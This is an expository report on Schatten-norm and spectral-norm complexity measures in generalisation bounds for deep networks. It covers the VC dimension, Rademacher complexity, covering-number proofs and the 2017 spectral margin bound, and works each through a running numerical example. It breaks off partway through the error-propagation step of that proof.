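# Schatten-norm and spectral-norm constraints as complexity measures in generalisation bounds for deep networks

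## Background: generalisation bounds and ways to measure a matrix

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Researchers have proved such bounds for neural networks since the 1990s. A neural network takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), applies a simple fixed function to each entry of the result, and repeats these two steps in each later layer. The number of layers is the depth, L, and the largest number of entries in any layer is the width, W. Training adjusts the weight matrices A₁, …, A_L until the network does well on n examples.

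One family of bounds depends on the sizes of a network's weight matrices. The size of a matrix can be measured as the largest factor by which it stretches any vector (the spectral norm), as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or as something closer to a count of the directions in which it acts at all. The Schatten norms put these measures on one scale, with the spectral norm at one end. Much of the research since 2017 concerns which point on that scale gives the best bound, and whether any gives a useful one.

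### The generalisation gap and the margin loss

Suppose the training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n) are independent draws from the same source as the new data, with x an input and y its correct class. A loss ℓ assigns each answer a penalty between 0 and 1. The generalisation gap of a network f is its expected loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data:

$$\text{gap}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

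The obvious penalty for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is awkward to work with, because it jumps: an arbitrarily small change in the network's output can move it from 0 to 1, so two nearly identical networks can have very different losses. The margin loss removes the jump. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, and its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. For a chosen threshold γ > 0, the margin loss is

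$$\ell_\gamma=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the margin is } 0 \text{ or less},\\ 1-\text{margin}/\gamma & \text{if the margin is between } 0 \text{ and } \gamma,\\ 0 & \text{if the margin is } \gamma \text{ or more.}\end{cases}$$

If the scores are 2.5, 1.9 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.6. With γ = 1 the loss is 0.4, and with γ = 0.5 it is 0.

The margin loss is at least the right-or-wrong loss and at most a loss that is 1 when the margin is γ or less and 0 otherwise. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use these two facts to show that the error rate on new data is at most the gap in margin loss between new and training data, plus the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less. A bound on the gap therefore gives a bound on the error rate.

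A larger γ makes the loss less steep and the gap easier to bound, but more training examples then count as failures. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction, so a sensible bound uses the margin only in a ratio with the size of the weights.

### Why the theorem covers a whole class of networks

For a single function fixed before anyone sees the data, the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expectation. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

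A trained network breaks the condition that the function be chosen independently of the data, since training uses the data to choose it. For example, a lookup table that returns the stored label for every training input and a default label for everything else has zero training error, but does no better than the default on new data. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here only because the table was chosen after seeing the data. It would apply to the same table if it were fixed beforehand.

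The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which means proving that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever function training picks. For a class of N functions, adding up the N chances of failure replaces ln(1/δ) with ln N + ln(1/δ), so a million candidate functions raise the 0.7 points above to only 1.4. But a neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so ln N is infinite. Rademacher complexity and covering numbers both give a finite quantity to use in place of ln N.

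### Rademacher complexity

Attach to each training example a random sign ξᵢ, plus or minus one with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class 𝒢 measures how well its best member can match those signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\right].$$

A class with one member scores 0, because the signs cancel on average. At the other extreme, a class of losses that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the training set scores 1/2.

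The link to generalisation is a textbook theorem, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use in the following form. Let 𝓕 be a class of networks and 𝓕_γ the class of their margin losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in 𝓕 satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{error on new data}]\le \text{training margin loss}+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F_\gamma)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

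The last term does not depend on the network, and is about 0.022 for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. The middle term matters most. It equals 1 for a class that reaches the extreme value of 1/2, and the bound is then vacuous because it allows an error rate of 100% or more. As Bartlett and colleagues point out, standard networks can fit any labelling of their training inputs, so the bound is vacuous for the class of all networks of a given shape. A useful bound requires a smaller class, obtained by restricting the weights, but restrictions do not guarantee one. Lecturers at the University of Washington told students in an autumn 2025 course that such bounds rarely fall below 1 when real values are plugged in.

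The proof has two steps. The first, symmetrisation, replaces the unknown true average with the average over a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves the distribution unchanged but flips the sign of their difference, which lets the proof introduce random signs. Separating the two samples then produces the factor 2. The second step uses McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one training example changes the worst gap in the class by at most a constant over n, so the worst gap stays close to its expected value.

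Linear functions show how a norm enters. Take all functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ whose weight vector w has length at most M, on inputs of length at most B. The set of such w is a norm ball of radius M, meaning all the objects whose norm is at most M. The best match to the signs is the w that points along the vector (1/n)Σξᵢxᵢ, and it achieves M times that vector's length. The random signs make all the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, which leaves at most B²/n. Hence the Rademacher complexity is at most

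$$\frac{MB}{\sqrt n},$$

whatever the number of weights. A linear function with a billion weights and a short weight vector counts as simple. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, took this as the model to aim for, and asked which matrix norms would give deep networks a bound equally free of depth and width.

### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

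For deep networks the supremum is harder to compute directly, and many proofs use covering numbers. The covering number N(ε) of a class is the smallest number of its members such that every function in the class lies within distance ε of one of them. The distance between two functions here is the root-mean-square difference of their values on the training examples.

The simplest example is the class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.1, five of them (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) are enough to cover the class, and at ε = 0.01 it takes fifty. A class with d independent parameters of this kind needs roughly (1/(2ε))^d functions, so ln N(ε) grows like d·ln(1/(2ε)), in proportion to the number of parameters. For norm balls, by contrast, ln N(ε) is typically at most R/ε², where R is computed from the norms and need not include the number of parameters.

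Dudley's entropy integral converts covering numbers into Rademacher complexity ("entropy" here means the logarithm of a covering number). If no function in the class has root-mean-square size above c, then for every α between 0 and c/2

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal G)\le 4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_{\alpha}^{c/2}\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\;d\varepsilon .$$

The bound sums the square root of the log covering number over scales from coarse to fine, stopping at a scale α small enough that the remaining error hardly matters, and divides the result by √n.

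The argument behind it is called chaining. We first approximate a function by its nearest neighbour in a coarse cover, then repeatedly correct the approximation by moving to the nearest neighbour in a cover twice as fine. At scale ε, each correction has size about ε and comes from a finite list whose length depends on N(ε). By Massart's lemma, the best of K functions of size ε has an expected correlation with random signs of at most ε√(2 ln K / n). Summing these bounds over the scales gives the integral. With a single fine cover, the square root of its large log covering number would instead be multiplied by the full size of the functions.

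For the class with d parameters, the integral converges as α goes to 0, and the complexity is a constant times √(d/n). For a norm ball with ln N(ε) ≤ R/ε², the integrand is √R/ε. With c = 1 and α = 1/n, the bound is 4/n + 12√(R/n)·ln(n/2), so the complexity is √(R/n) up to a logarithmic factor. Proving a norm-based bound for a deep network this way therefore mostly means finding a small R for the whole network. Bartlett and colleagues did this by covering the network one layer at a time.

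The general results behind these bounds have machine-checked proofs. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves the symmetrisation argument, McDiarmid's inequality and the Dudley bound above in the proof checker Lean. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) does the same for a more general version of Dudley's theorem and adds tools for a sharper method, which takes the supremum only over functions close to the best one in the class. Bartlett and colleagues, like Ledent and colleagues, take the supremum over a whole norm ball. When norm-based bounds are loose, the cause is the choice of class or the estimate of its covering number.

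### The Schatten family

Any matrix A maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the factors by which A stretches space along its principal directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. For p > 0, the Schatten p-norm is

$$\|A\|_{p}=\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 2, the Schatten p-norm equals the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. At p = 1, it is the nuclear norm (also called the trace norm), the sum of the singular values. As p tends to infinity, it approaches the largest singular value σ₁, which is the spectral norm and is written ‖A‖ without a subscript.

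Take the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1, 0.1), whose singular values are its diagonal entries.

| p | Schatten p-norm or quasi-norm | Sum of p-th powers |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (spectral) | 3 | – |
| 2 (Frobenius) | 3.16 | 10.01 |
| 1 (nuclear) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/2 | about 9.3 | 3.05 |
| 1/10 | about 44,000 | 2.91 |
| towards 0 | grows without limit | tends to 3 |

As p falls towards 0, the quasi-norm grows without bound because of the outer power 1/p, while the sum of p-th powers approaches the rank, 3, since any positive number raised to a power near 0 is near 1. For this reason, bounds that exploit low rank contain the sum of p-th powers. The singular value 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at p = 2, but 0.32 at p = 1/2 and almost 1 when p is close to 0. Intermediate values of p thus give a soft count, in which a weak direction adds between 0 and 1.

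The sum depends on the overall scale of the matrix, so Ledent and colleagues divide it by the p-th power of the spectral norm. For the example at p = 1/2, this ratio is 1.76. It would be 1 if only one singular value were nonzero and 3 if all three were equal. At p = 2 the ratio is called the stable rank, which is 1.11 here.

Below p = 1 the formula no longer defines a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires the size of a sum to be at most the sum of the sizes. At p = 1/2, for example, the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum, the identity matrix, has size (√1 + √1)² = 4, twice what the inequality allows. The formula instead defines a quasi-norm, which satisfies the inequality once the right-hand side is multiplied by a constant (2 at p = 1/2). The unit ball is also no longer convex, since it contains both matrices but not their midpoint,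 diag(1/2, 1/2), which has size 2.

Researchers accepted these defects because of the quasi-norm's link with rank. One way to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements is to minimise its rank, but this is very hard. *A Perturbation Inequality for the Schatten-p Quasi-Norm* (2012) describes the quasi-norm as a substitute that generally recovers matrices better in practice than the nuclear norm, although minimising it is also NP-hard in general. *Tractable and Scalable Schatten Quasi-Norm Approximations for Rank Minimization* (2018) likewise describes it as a closer approximation to the rank than the nuclear norm. Proofs can often use the p-th power of the quasi-norm instead, which does satisfy the triangle inequality (in the example above, 2 ≤ 1 + 1). *Comparison of Matrix Norm Sparsification* (2022) makes a repair of this kind, which gives worse constants.

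The (2,1) norm also recurs in these bounds, although it is not a Schatten norm. Here it means the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of a weight matrix; papers often write it as a norm of the transposed matrix. It depends on how the weights are spread over the rows as well as on the singular values. For example, a 1000 by 1000 matrix of rank one whose nonzero singular value is 1 has every Schatten norm equal to 1, but its (2,1) norm is 1 if only one row is nonzero and √1000 ≈ 32 if all rows have equal length.

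### How far a network can magnify an input

Write the network as f(x) = A_L·ReLU(A_{L−1} ⋯ ReLU(A₁x)), where ReLU replaces each negative entry by zero. Feed it two inputs a distance r apart. After the first matrix they are at most ‖A₁‖·r apart, because the spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, and the difference of two vectors is a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the distance does not grow there. The second matrix multiplies it by at most ‖A₂‖, and so on to the end:

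$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|\Big)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For the network f, this constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Since f(0) = 0, an input of length at most B gives an output of length at most B times that product. Likewise, if a proof replaces one weight matrix with a nearby one from a cover, the later layers can magnify the resulting error by at most the product of their spectral norms.

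The product of spectral norms depends heavily on depth. Ten layers of spectral norm 1.1 allow a magnification of about 2.6, and ten of spectral norm 2 allow 1,024. The product can also greatly overstate how much a network magnifies its input. With A₁ = diag(1, 0) and A₂ = diag(0, 1), the product is 1, but the network outputs zero for every input because A₂ removes the only coordinate that A₁ keeps.

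### From a fixed norm ball to any trained network

The theorems above need a class fixed in advance, such as all networks whose matrices have spectral norm at most s. But we don't know before training how large s must be. Choosing s afterwards would make the class depend on the training data, as in the lookup table example, and choosing a very large s to be safe would make the bound too loose to be useful.

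The trained network's norm isn't known in advance, so we prove the bound for every radius k = 1, 2, 3, …, letting the bound for radius k fail with probability at most δ/(k(k+1)). These probabilities sum to δ, so by a union bound all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, we use the smallest of these radii that contains the network. If the trained norm is 57.3, that radius is 58, and the ln(2/δ) under the square root increases by ln(58·59) ≈ 8.1. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, this raises the last term of the theorem from 0.022 to 0.035.

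Bartlett and colleagues take a union bound over a grid of values for the margin, the total size of the training inputs, and the spectral and (2,1) norms of every layer. They space the layer norms at steps of 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The steps need to be small because the bound multiplies the spectral norms together. If a ten-layer network has spectral norms of 1, rounding each up to 1.1 raises their product to 2.6, while rounding each up to 2 raises it to 1,024. Ledent and colleagues extend the union bound to the exponent p, so one may pick the best p for each layer after training.

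Many bounds measure the distance of each trained matrix from a reference matrix, which must be chosen without looking at the data. The usual choices are zero and the random initial weights. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. Bounds that are smaller for low-rank matrices tend to be tightest with zero as the reference, since a low-rank matrix minus random initial weights no longer has low rank.

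### The running example

Formulas with many norms are hard to compare by eye, so this report evaluates them all on one invented network. It has depth L = 10, and every weight matrix is 1000 by 1000 with rank 10, all ten nonzero singular values equal to 1, and rows of equal Euclidean norm. Inputs have Euclidean norm 1 and the margin is 1. The training set has n = 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Ledent and colleagues use the same kind of matrix, with unit spectral norm and equal nonzero singular values, to show how a product of Frobenius norms grows with depth.

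Each matrix has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm √10 ≈ 3.16 and nuclear norm 10. The p-th powers of its singular values sum to 10 for every p. Each row has length 0.1, so the (2,1) norm is 100. Across the ten layers, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the product of Frobenius norms is 100,000. The network has 10 million weights, but ten matrices of this rank have only about 200,000 free parameters in total. Here √n is about 224, so a bound of the form C/√n is below 1 only if C is below about 224.

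The example gives only orders of magnitude, and the constants and logarithms it drops are large. In the fully explicit version of the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues, the dropped factor on the main term is 144·ln(n)·ln(2W), about 12,000 for this network. The union bound over radii adds a further 0.14 at δ = 0.01. The example also favours any bound that contains the product of spectral norms, because it sets that product to 1. Its numbers can be used to rank the bounds, but not as guarantees about an error rate.

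## From counting weights to measuring them, 1996–2016

The earliest generalisation bounds for neural networks used the number of weights, P, as the complexity measure. Researchers later turned to the size of the weights, mainly because networks worked with far fewer training examples than these bounds required.

### The VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, straight lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class of VC dimension d trained on n examples, the generalisation gap is at most √(d/n), up to constants and logarithms, for any data distribution. The bound is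 vacuous when d exceeds n.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. They showed that if a network with P weights fits roughly P/ε training examples well enough, its error rate on new data is very likely at most ε. For an error rate of 10%, that is about ten examples per weight. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, showed that the VC dimension of two-layer threshold networks is at least proportional to P. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data is therefore impossible with many fewer examples than weights.

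The VC dimension of ReLU networks also depends on depth. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved that the largest VC dimension of a network with P weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of PL·ln(P/L) and PL·ln P. The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. The first layer picks out the weight that belongs to the input, and the later layers read off its digits, so a deeper network can retrieve more labels from each weight. The construction needs very large weights to magnify differences in the late digits until they change the answer, but P does not depend on the size of the weights.

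For the running example, which has 10 million weights, √(PL/n) ≈ 45. Counting only the 200,000 free parameters of its rank-10 matrices lowers this to about 6, which is still vacuous.

### Bartlett's bound on the size of the weights

In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), Bartlett pointed out that networks often did well with considerably fewer training examples than weights, and proved a bound that could explain why. The bound covers networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range. It requires the absolute values of the weights entering each unit to add up to at most A, but does not limit the number of units.

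The VC dimension of a class of networks with bounded weights can be infinite, because networks with tiny weights can still produce every pattern of labels, even if their outputs differ only slightly. Bartlett instead used the fat-shattering dimension, which counts a pattern only if the class can produce it with every output at least γ above or below a reference value.

The number of units drops out of the bound because a limited number of terms can approximate the weighted sum that each unit receives from the layer below. If the absolute weights add up to A, the sum is A times a weighted average of that layer's outputs, some with their signs flipped. By a lemma due to Bernard Maurey, when the outputs lie between −1 and 1, an average of k well-chosen terms comes within 1/√k of the full average. For A = 5, a hundred terms reproduce the sum to within 0.5, whether the layer has a thousand units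 or a million.

Bartlett's bound, however, grows steeply with depth. For a fixed γ, it scales as (cA)^{L(L+1)/2}/√n, where c is a constant. With cA = 2, the numerator is 8 for two layers and about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten. The bound thus gave a plausible account of shallow sigmoid networks, but it did not cover ReLU networks, whose units have unbounded output.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, revisited the question for ReLU networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and MNIST without penalising the weights. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as they added more. It also kept falling in smaller experiments where they changed 5% of the labels at random. They suggested that training favours solutions with a small norm, and that extra units make smaller norms possible.

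### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* that norms alone can limit the complexity of a ReLU network of any width, for a family of norms that includes the Frobenius norm.

Let M_k be the largest Frobenius norm allowed for A_k, and let the network have a single output, so that A_L is one row. Write h_k(x) for the output of layer k, so that h₀(x) = x and h_k(x) = ReLU(A_k h_{k−1}(x)). The proof tracks how well the first k layers can match random signs:

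$$T_k=\mathbb{E}_\xi\ \sup_{A_1,\dots,A_k}\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,h_k(x_i)\Big\|.$$

The last layer is linear in h_{L−1}, so it behaves like the linear functions of the previous section. Multiplying the vector inside the norm by A_L gives at most M_L times the vector's length, so the Rademacher complexity of the network is at most M_L·T_{L−1}.

Each hidden layer takes three steps. The first replaces the whole layer by a single unit. Let a_j be the j-th row of A_k and u_j the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c ≥ 0, the length of each row factors out:

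$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i \xi_i h_k(x_i)\Big\|^2=\sum_j \|a_j\|^2\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \xi_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot h_{k-1}(x_i))\Big)^2 .$$

The squared row lengths add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which is at most M_k². No matter how the layer divides this total among its rows, the sum cannot exceed M_k² times the largest of the squared terms, so the worst case puts all the weight into one row. This step contributes the factor M_k and removes the dependence on width, since adding rows cannot increase the worst case.

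The second step removes the ReLU, which maps zero to zero and never moves two numbers further apart. Applying such a function cannot improve how well a class matches random signs. But the expression now contains an absolute value, because a strong negative match makes the vector as long as a strong positive one. The proof bounds the absolute value by the positive part plus the negative part, and this introduces the factor 2 because the two parts are equal on average, since flipping all the signs swaps them.

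In the third step, the remaining sum is the product of a vector of length 1 with (1/n)Σξᵢh_{k−1}(xᵢ), so it is at most the length of the latter. That is the original quantity for one layer fewer, and so

$$T_k\le 2M_k\,T_{k-1}.$$

At the bottom, T₀ involves only the inputs, and the linear calculation gives T₀ ≤ B/√n. Applying the inequality to all L − 1 hidden layers gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le \frac{B\,2^{L-1}\prod_{k=1}^{L}M_k}{\sqrt n}.$$

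Golowich and colleagues quote the bound with 2^L in place of 2^{L−1}. The margin loss, whose slope is 1/γ, adds a factor of 1/γ.

The choice of the Frobenius norm matters in the first step. If we limit the length of each row separately, the same argument gives an extra factor of √W per hidden layer, and a simple construction shows that some dependence on width is unavoidable. Suppose we make W copies of any unit and add a layer that averages them. The network still computes the same function, and each copy's row is as long as the original's. The averaging row has W entries of 1/W, so its length is 1/√W. Repeating this makes the product of row limits as small as we like without changing the function. Under the Frobenius norm, the W copies together are √W times as large as the original, which cancels the factor of 1/√W.

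Neyshabur and colleagues also showed that layer-by-layer induction of this kind cannot avoid exponential growth with depth for ReLU networks. In their example with three data points, adding a layer raises the Rademacher complexity from 12/16 to 13/16 even though the norm limit stays the same. Ledent and colleagues describe a recent peeling bound for networks with limits on both norm and rank that also grows exponentially, though the researchers who proved the bound conjecture that a more careful analysis would remove this growth.

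### What the bound gives in numbers

For the running example, the 2015 bound is 1,024 × 100,000 / 224 ≈ 460,000, about ten thousand times larger than the figure from counting weights. The comparison changes for shallow networks. The table uses the running example's matrices at several depths and drops constants and logarithms.

| Depth L | Counting weights, √(PL/n) | 2015 norm bound |
|---|---|---|
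| 2 | 8.9 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 18 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 22 | 45 |
| 10 | 45 | 460,000 |

With two layers, the norm bound is far tighter than the counting bound, and it would stay at 0.18 if each layer had a million units and the same singular values. But each additional layer multiplies the norm bound by 2√10 ≈ 6.3, while the counting bound grows only in proportion to depth. At ten layers, reducing the norm bound to 1 would take about 10¹⁶ training examples, compared with 100 million for the counting bound.

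The factor 2^L, which Golowich and colleagues later removed, is the smaller part of the problem. Without it, the product of Frobenius norms divided by √n is still about 450.

Removing W from the formula did not help much because the Frobenius norm usually depends on the width. A 1000 by 1000 matrix whose singular values all equal 1 has a Frobenius norm of √1000 ≈ 32, and the product of ten such norms is 10¹⁵. In general, the Frobenius norm is the spectral norm times the square root of the stable rank, so the bound multiplies these square roots across layers. Yet the running example can never output a vector longer than its input, because its spectral norms are all 1. Its Frobenius norms measure how many directions each matrix acts in, and multiplying that number across layers seems wrong.

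### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a better way of counting weights would not solve the problem. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, then trained standard image classifiers with the same optimiser and settings as for the true labels. The runs reported here used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and no data augmentation. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

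| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

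The Inception network's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels with no retuning of its settings.

A bound that depends only on the architecture, the optimiser, the number of examples and the input images has the same value in both runs, with true labels and with random ones. It must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels, so it is at least 90 points for true labels, where the real gap is 14. This rules out the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class as explanations. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much one training example can change the result of training, because its definition takes the worst case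 over labels.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label experiment also counts against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable networks formed a simple class, training error would be close to true error, so random labels would produce a high training error, but they produced almost none.

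The remaining candidates are quantities that depend on the function that training found. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists margins and norms among the things that an informative bound must include. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations based on the simplicity of a single trained network, such as its low norm, lack a theorem linking that simplicity to generalisation. Norm bounds do provide such a theorem, by placing the network in the smallest norm ball that contains it, but the resulting bounds are vacuous for deep networks.

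Two results suggest that norms should differ between the two runs. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, places one ReLU's bend just before each projected point, and sets the output weights from left to right so that each fits the next label without changing the outputs at earlier points. Where neighbouring points are close together and have different labels, the function must be steep, which takes large weights. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, although the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted them.

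In the experiments of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner layers also differed in rank, which was low after training on true labels and much higher after training on random ones. A measure that increases with rank would therefore correctly assign higher complexity to the networks trained on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues doubted that the 2015 norm bounds explained their results, and gave an example in which the solution with the larger norm generalised better. They fitted MNIST with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a fixed, very large set of features, and always took the solution of smallest norm. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised that norm from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because preprocessing also changes the features, and the linear bound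 MB/√n depends on the norms of both the feature vectors and the weights.

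## The spectral-norm margin bound of 2017 and its covering-number proof

In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound that multiplies the layers' spectral norms instead of their Frobenius norms. The bound also depends on a second norm of each weight matrix, but through a sum over the layers.

### The theorem

Let Mᵢ be the reference matrix for layer i, fixed before training. The spectral complexity of a network is

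$$R_A=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{\|A_i-M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

where the (2,1) norm is the sum of the row lengths. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every ReLU network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{error on new data}]\le \text{share of training margins}\le\gamma\;+\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R_A\ln W}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

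The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. B can be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, so a few unusually long inputs loosen the bound only a little.

The first factor of R_A is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so B times this factor bounds the norm of the output, and dividing by γ compares that bound with the margin. If the reference matrices are zero, rescaling the last weight matrix changes R_A and the margins in the same proportion, so the generalisation bound stays the same.

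The second factor depends on the ratio of the (2,1) norm to the spectral norm in each layer. Rescaling the matrix does not change this ratio. It is 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero row and 1,000 for a 1,000 by 1,000 orthogonal matrix, whose rows all have length 1. If all L layers have the same ratio r, the second factor equals r·L^{3/2}.

The theorem also covers other activation functions that map zero to zero, if the product in R_A includes their Lipschitz constants. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region of an image, has Lipschitz constant 1 when the regions do not overlap.

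### Covering one linear layer by random sampling

Each training example gives a layer one input vector z. For a single layer, we need a finite list of matrices such that every allowed weight matrix A has some Â on the list whose outputs Âz lie within a root-mean-square distance ε of Az over the training examples.

Maurey's lemma, which Bartlett used in 1996 for the weighted sum entering a single unit, also gives the list of matrices needed for the cover. The proof replaces the full matrix with one built from k sampled entries. The error depends on k and not on the number of entries in the full matrix, which can be as large as W².

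Each building block is a matrix with a single nonzero entry. A matrix with a 1 in row j and column l copies coordinate l of its input to coordinate j of its output. Dividing this matrix by c_l, the root-mean-square value of coordinate l over the training examples, gives a block whose outputs have root-mean-square length 1. Since the entry can have either sign, there are at most 2W² blocks.

The matrix A is a sum of these blocks with weights |A_{jl}|·c_l. Let β be the total of the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights in row j add up to at most the length of that row times D, where D is the root-mean-square length of the vectors z. Adding up the rows gives

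$$\beta=\sum_{j,l}|A_{jl}|\,c_l\;\le\;D\,\|A\|_{2,1}.$$

Now draw k blocks independently at random, each with probability proportional to its weight, and let Â be β times their average. The expected value of Â is A. One draw, scaled by β, has outputs of root-mean-square length β, so its variance is at most β². Averaging k draws divides the variance by k, so the expected squared error is at most β²/k. At least one selection of k blocks must have squared error no larger than this expected value, and therefore error at most β/√k.

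Setting k = β²/ε² brings the error down to ε. With k choices from 2W² blocks there are at most (2W²)^k possible matrices. If b is the largest (2,1) norm allowed, then β is at most Db, and replacing β by this value lets one list serve every A. Up to rounding k to a whole number,

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{D^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln(2W^2).$$

The width appears only inside the logarithm. In the first layer of the running example, D = 1 and b = 100, so a precision of 0.5 takes 40,000 sampled blocks, and the log covering number is at most about 580,000.

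This count treats selections that differ only in order as different. A count that ignores order is much smaller once k exceeds the number of blocks. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses such a count to extend the cover to convolutional layers, which apply one small kernel of weights at every position of the input. The matrix for such a layer repeats the kernel in every row, so its (2,1) norm counts the same weights once for each position.

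### Passing the error through the later layers

The inputs to a later layer depend on all the earlier weights, so there are infinitely many possible inputs to cover. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this problem by covering the layers in order. They build a list of matrices that approximate layer 1 on the training inputs. For each matrix on that list, they compute the resulting inputs to layer 2 and build a separate list for layer 2 on those inputs, then do the same for each later layer. The number of approximate networks is at most the product of the list sizes, so its logarithm is at most the sum of the logarithms of the list sizes.

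Let hᵢ be the true output of layer i and ĥᵢ the output of the approximate network. Let sᵢ be the largest spectral norm allowed in layer i, and εᵢ the precision of its cover. Before the ReLU, which never increases a distance, the error is at most

$$\|A_ih_{i-1}-\hat A_i\hat h_{i-1}\|\le\|A_i(h_{i-1}-\hat h_{i-1})\|+\|(A_i-\hat A_i)\hat h_{i-1}\|\le s_i\,\|h_{i-1}-\hat h_{i-1}\|+\varepsilon_i .$$

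Each layer multiplies the error that reaches it by at most its spectral norm, then adds an error of its own. At the output, the total is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}s_j .$$

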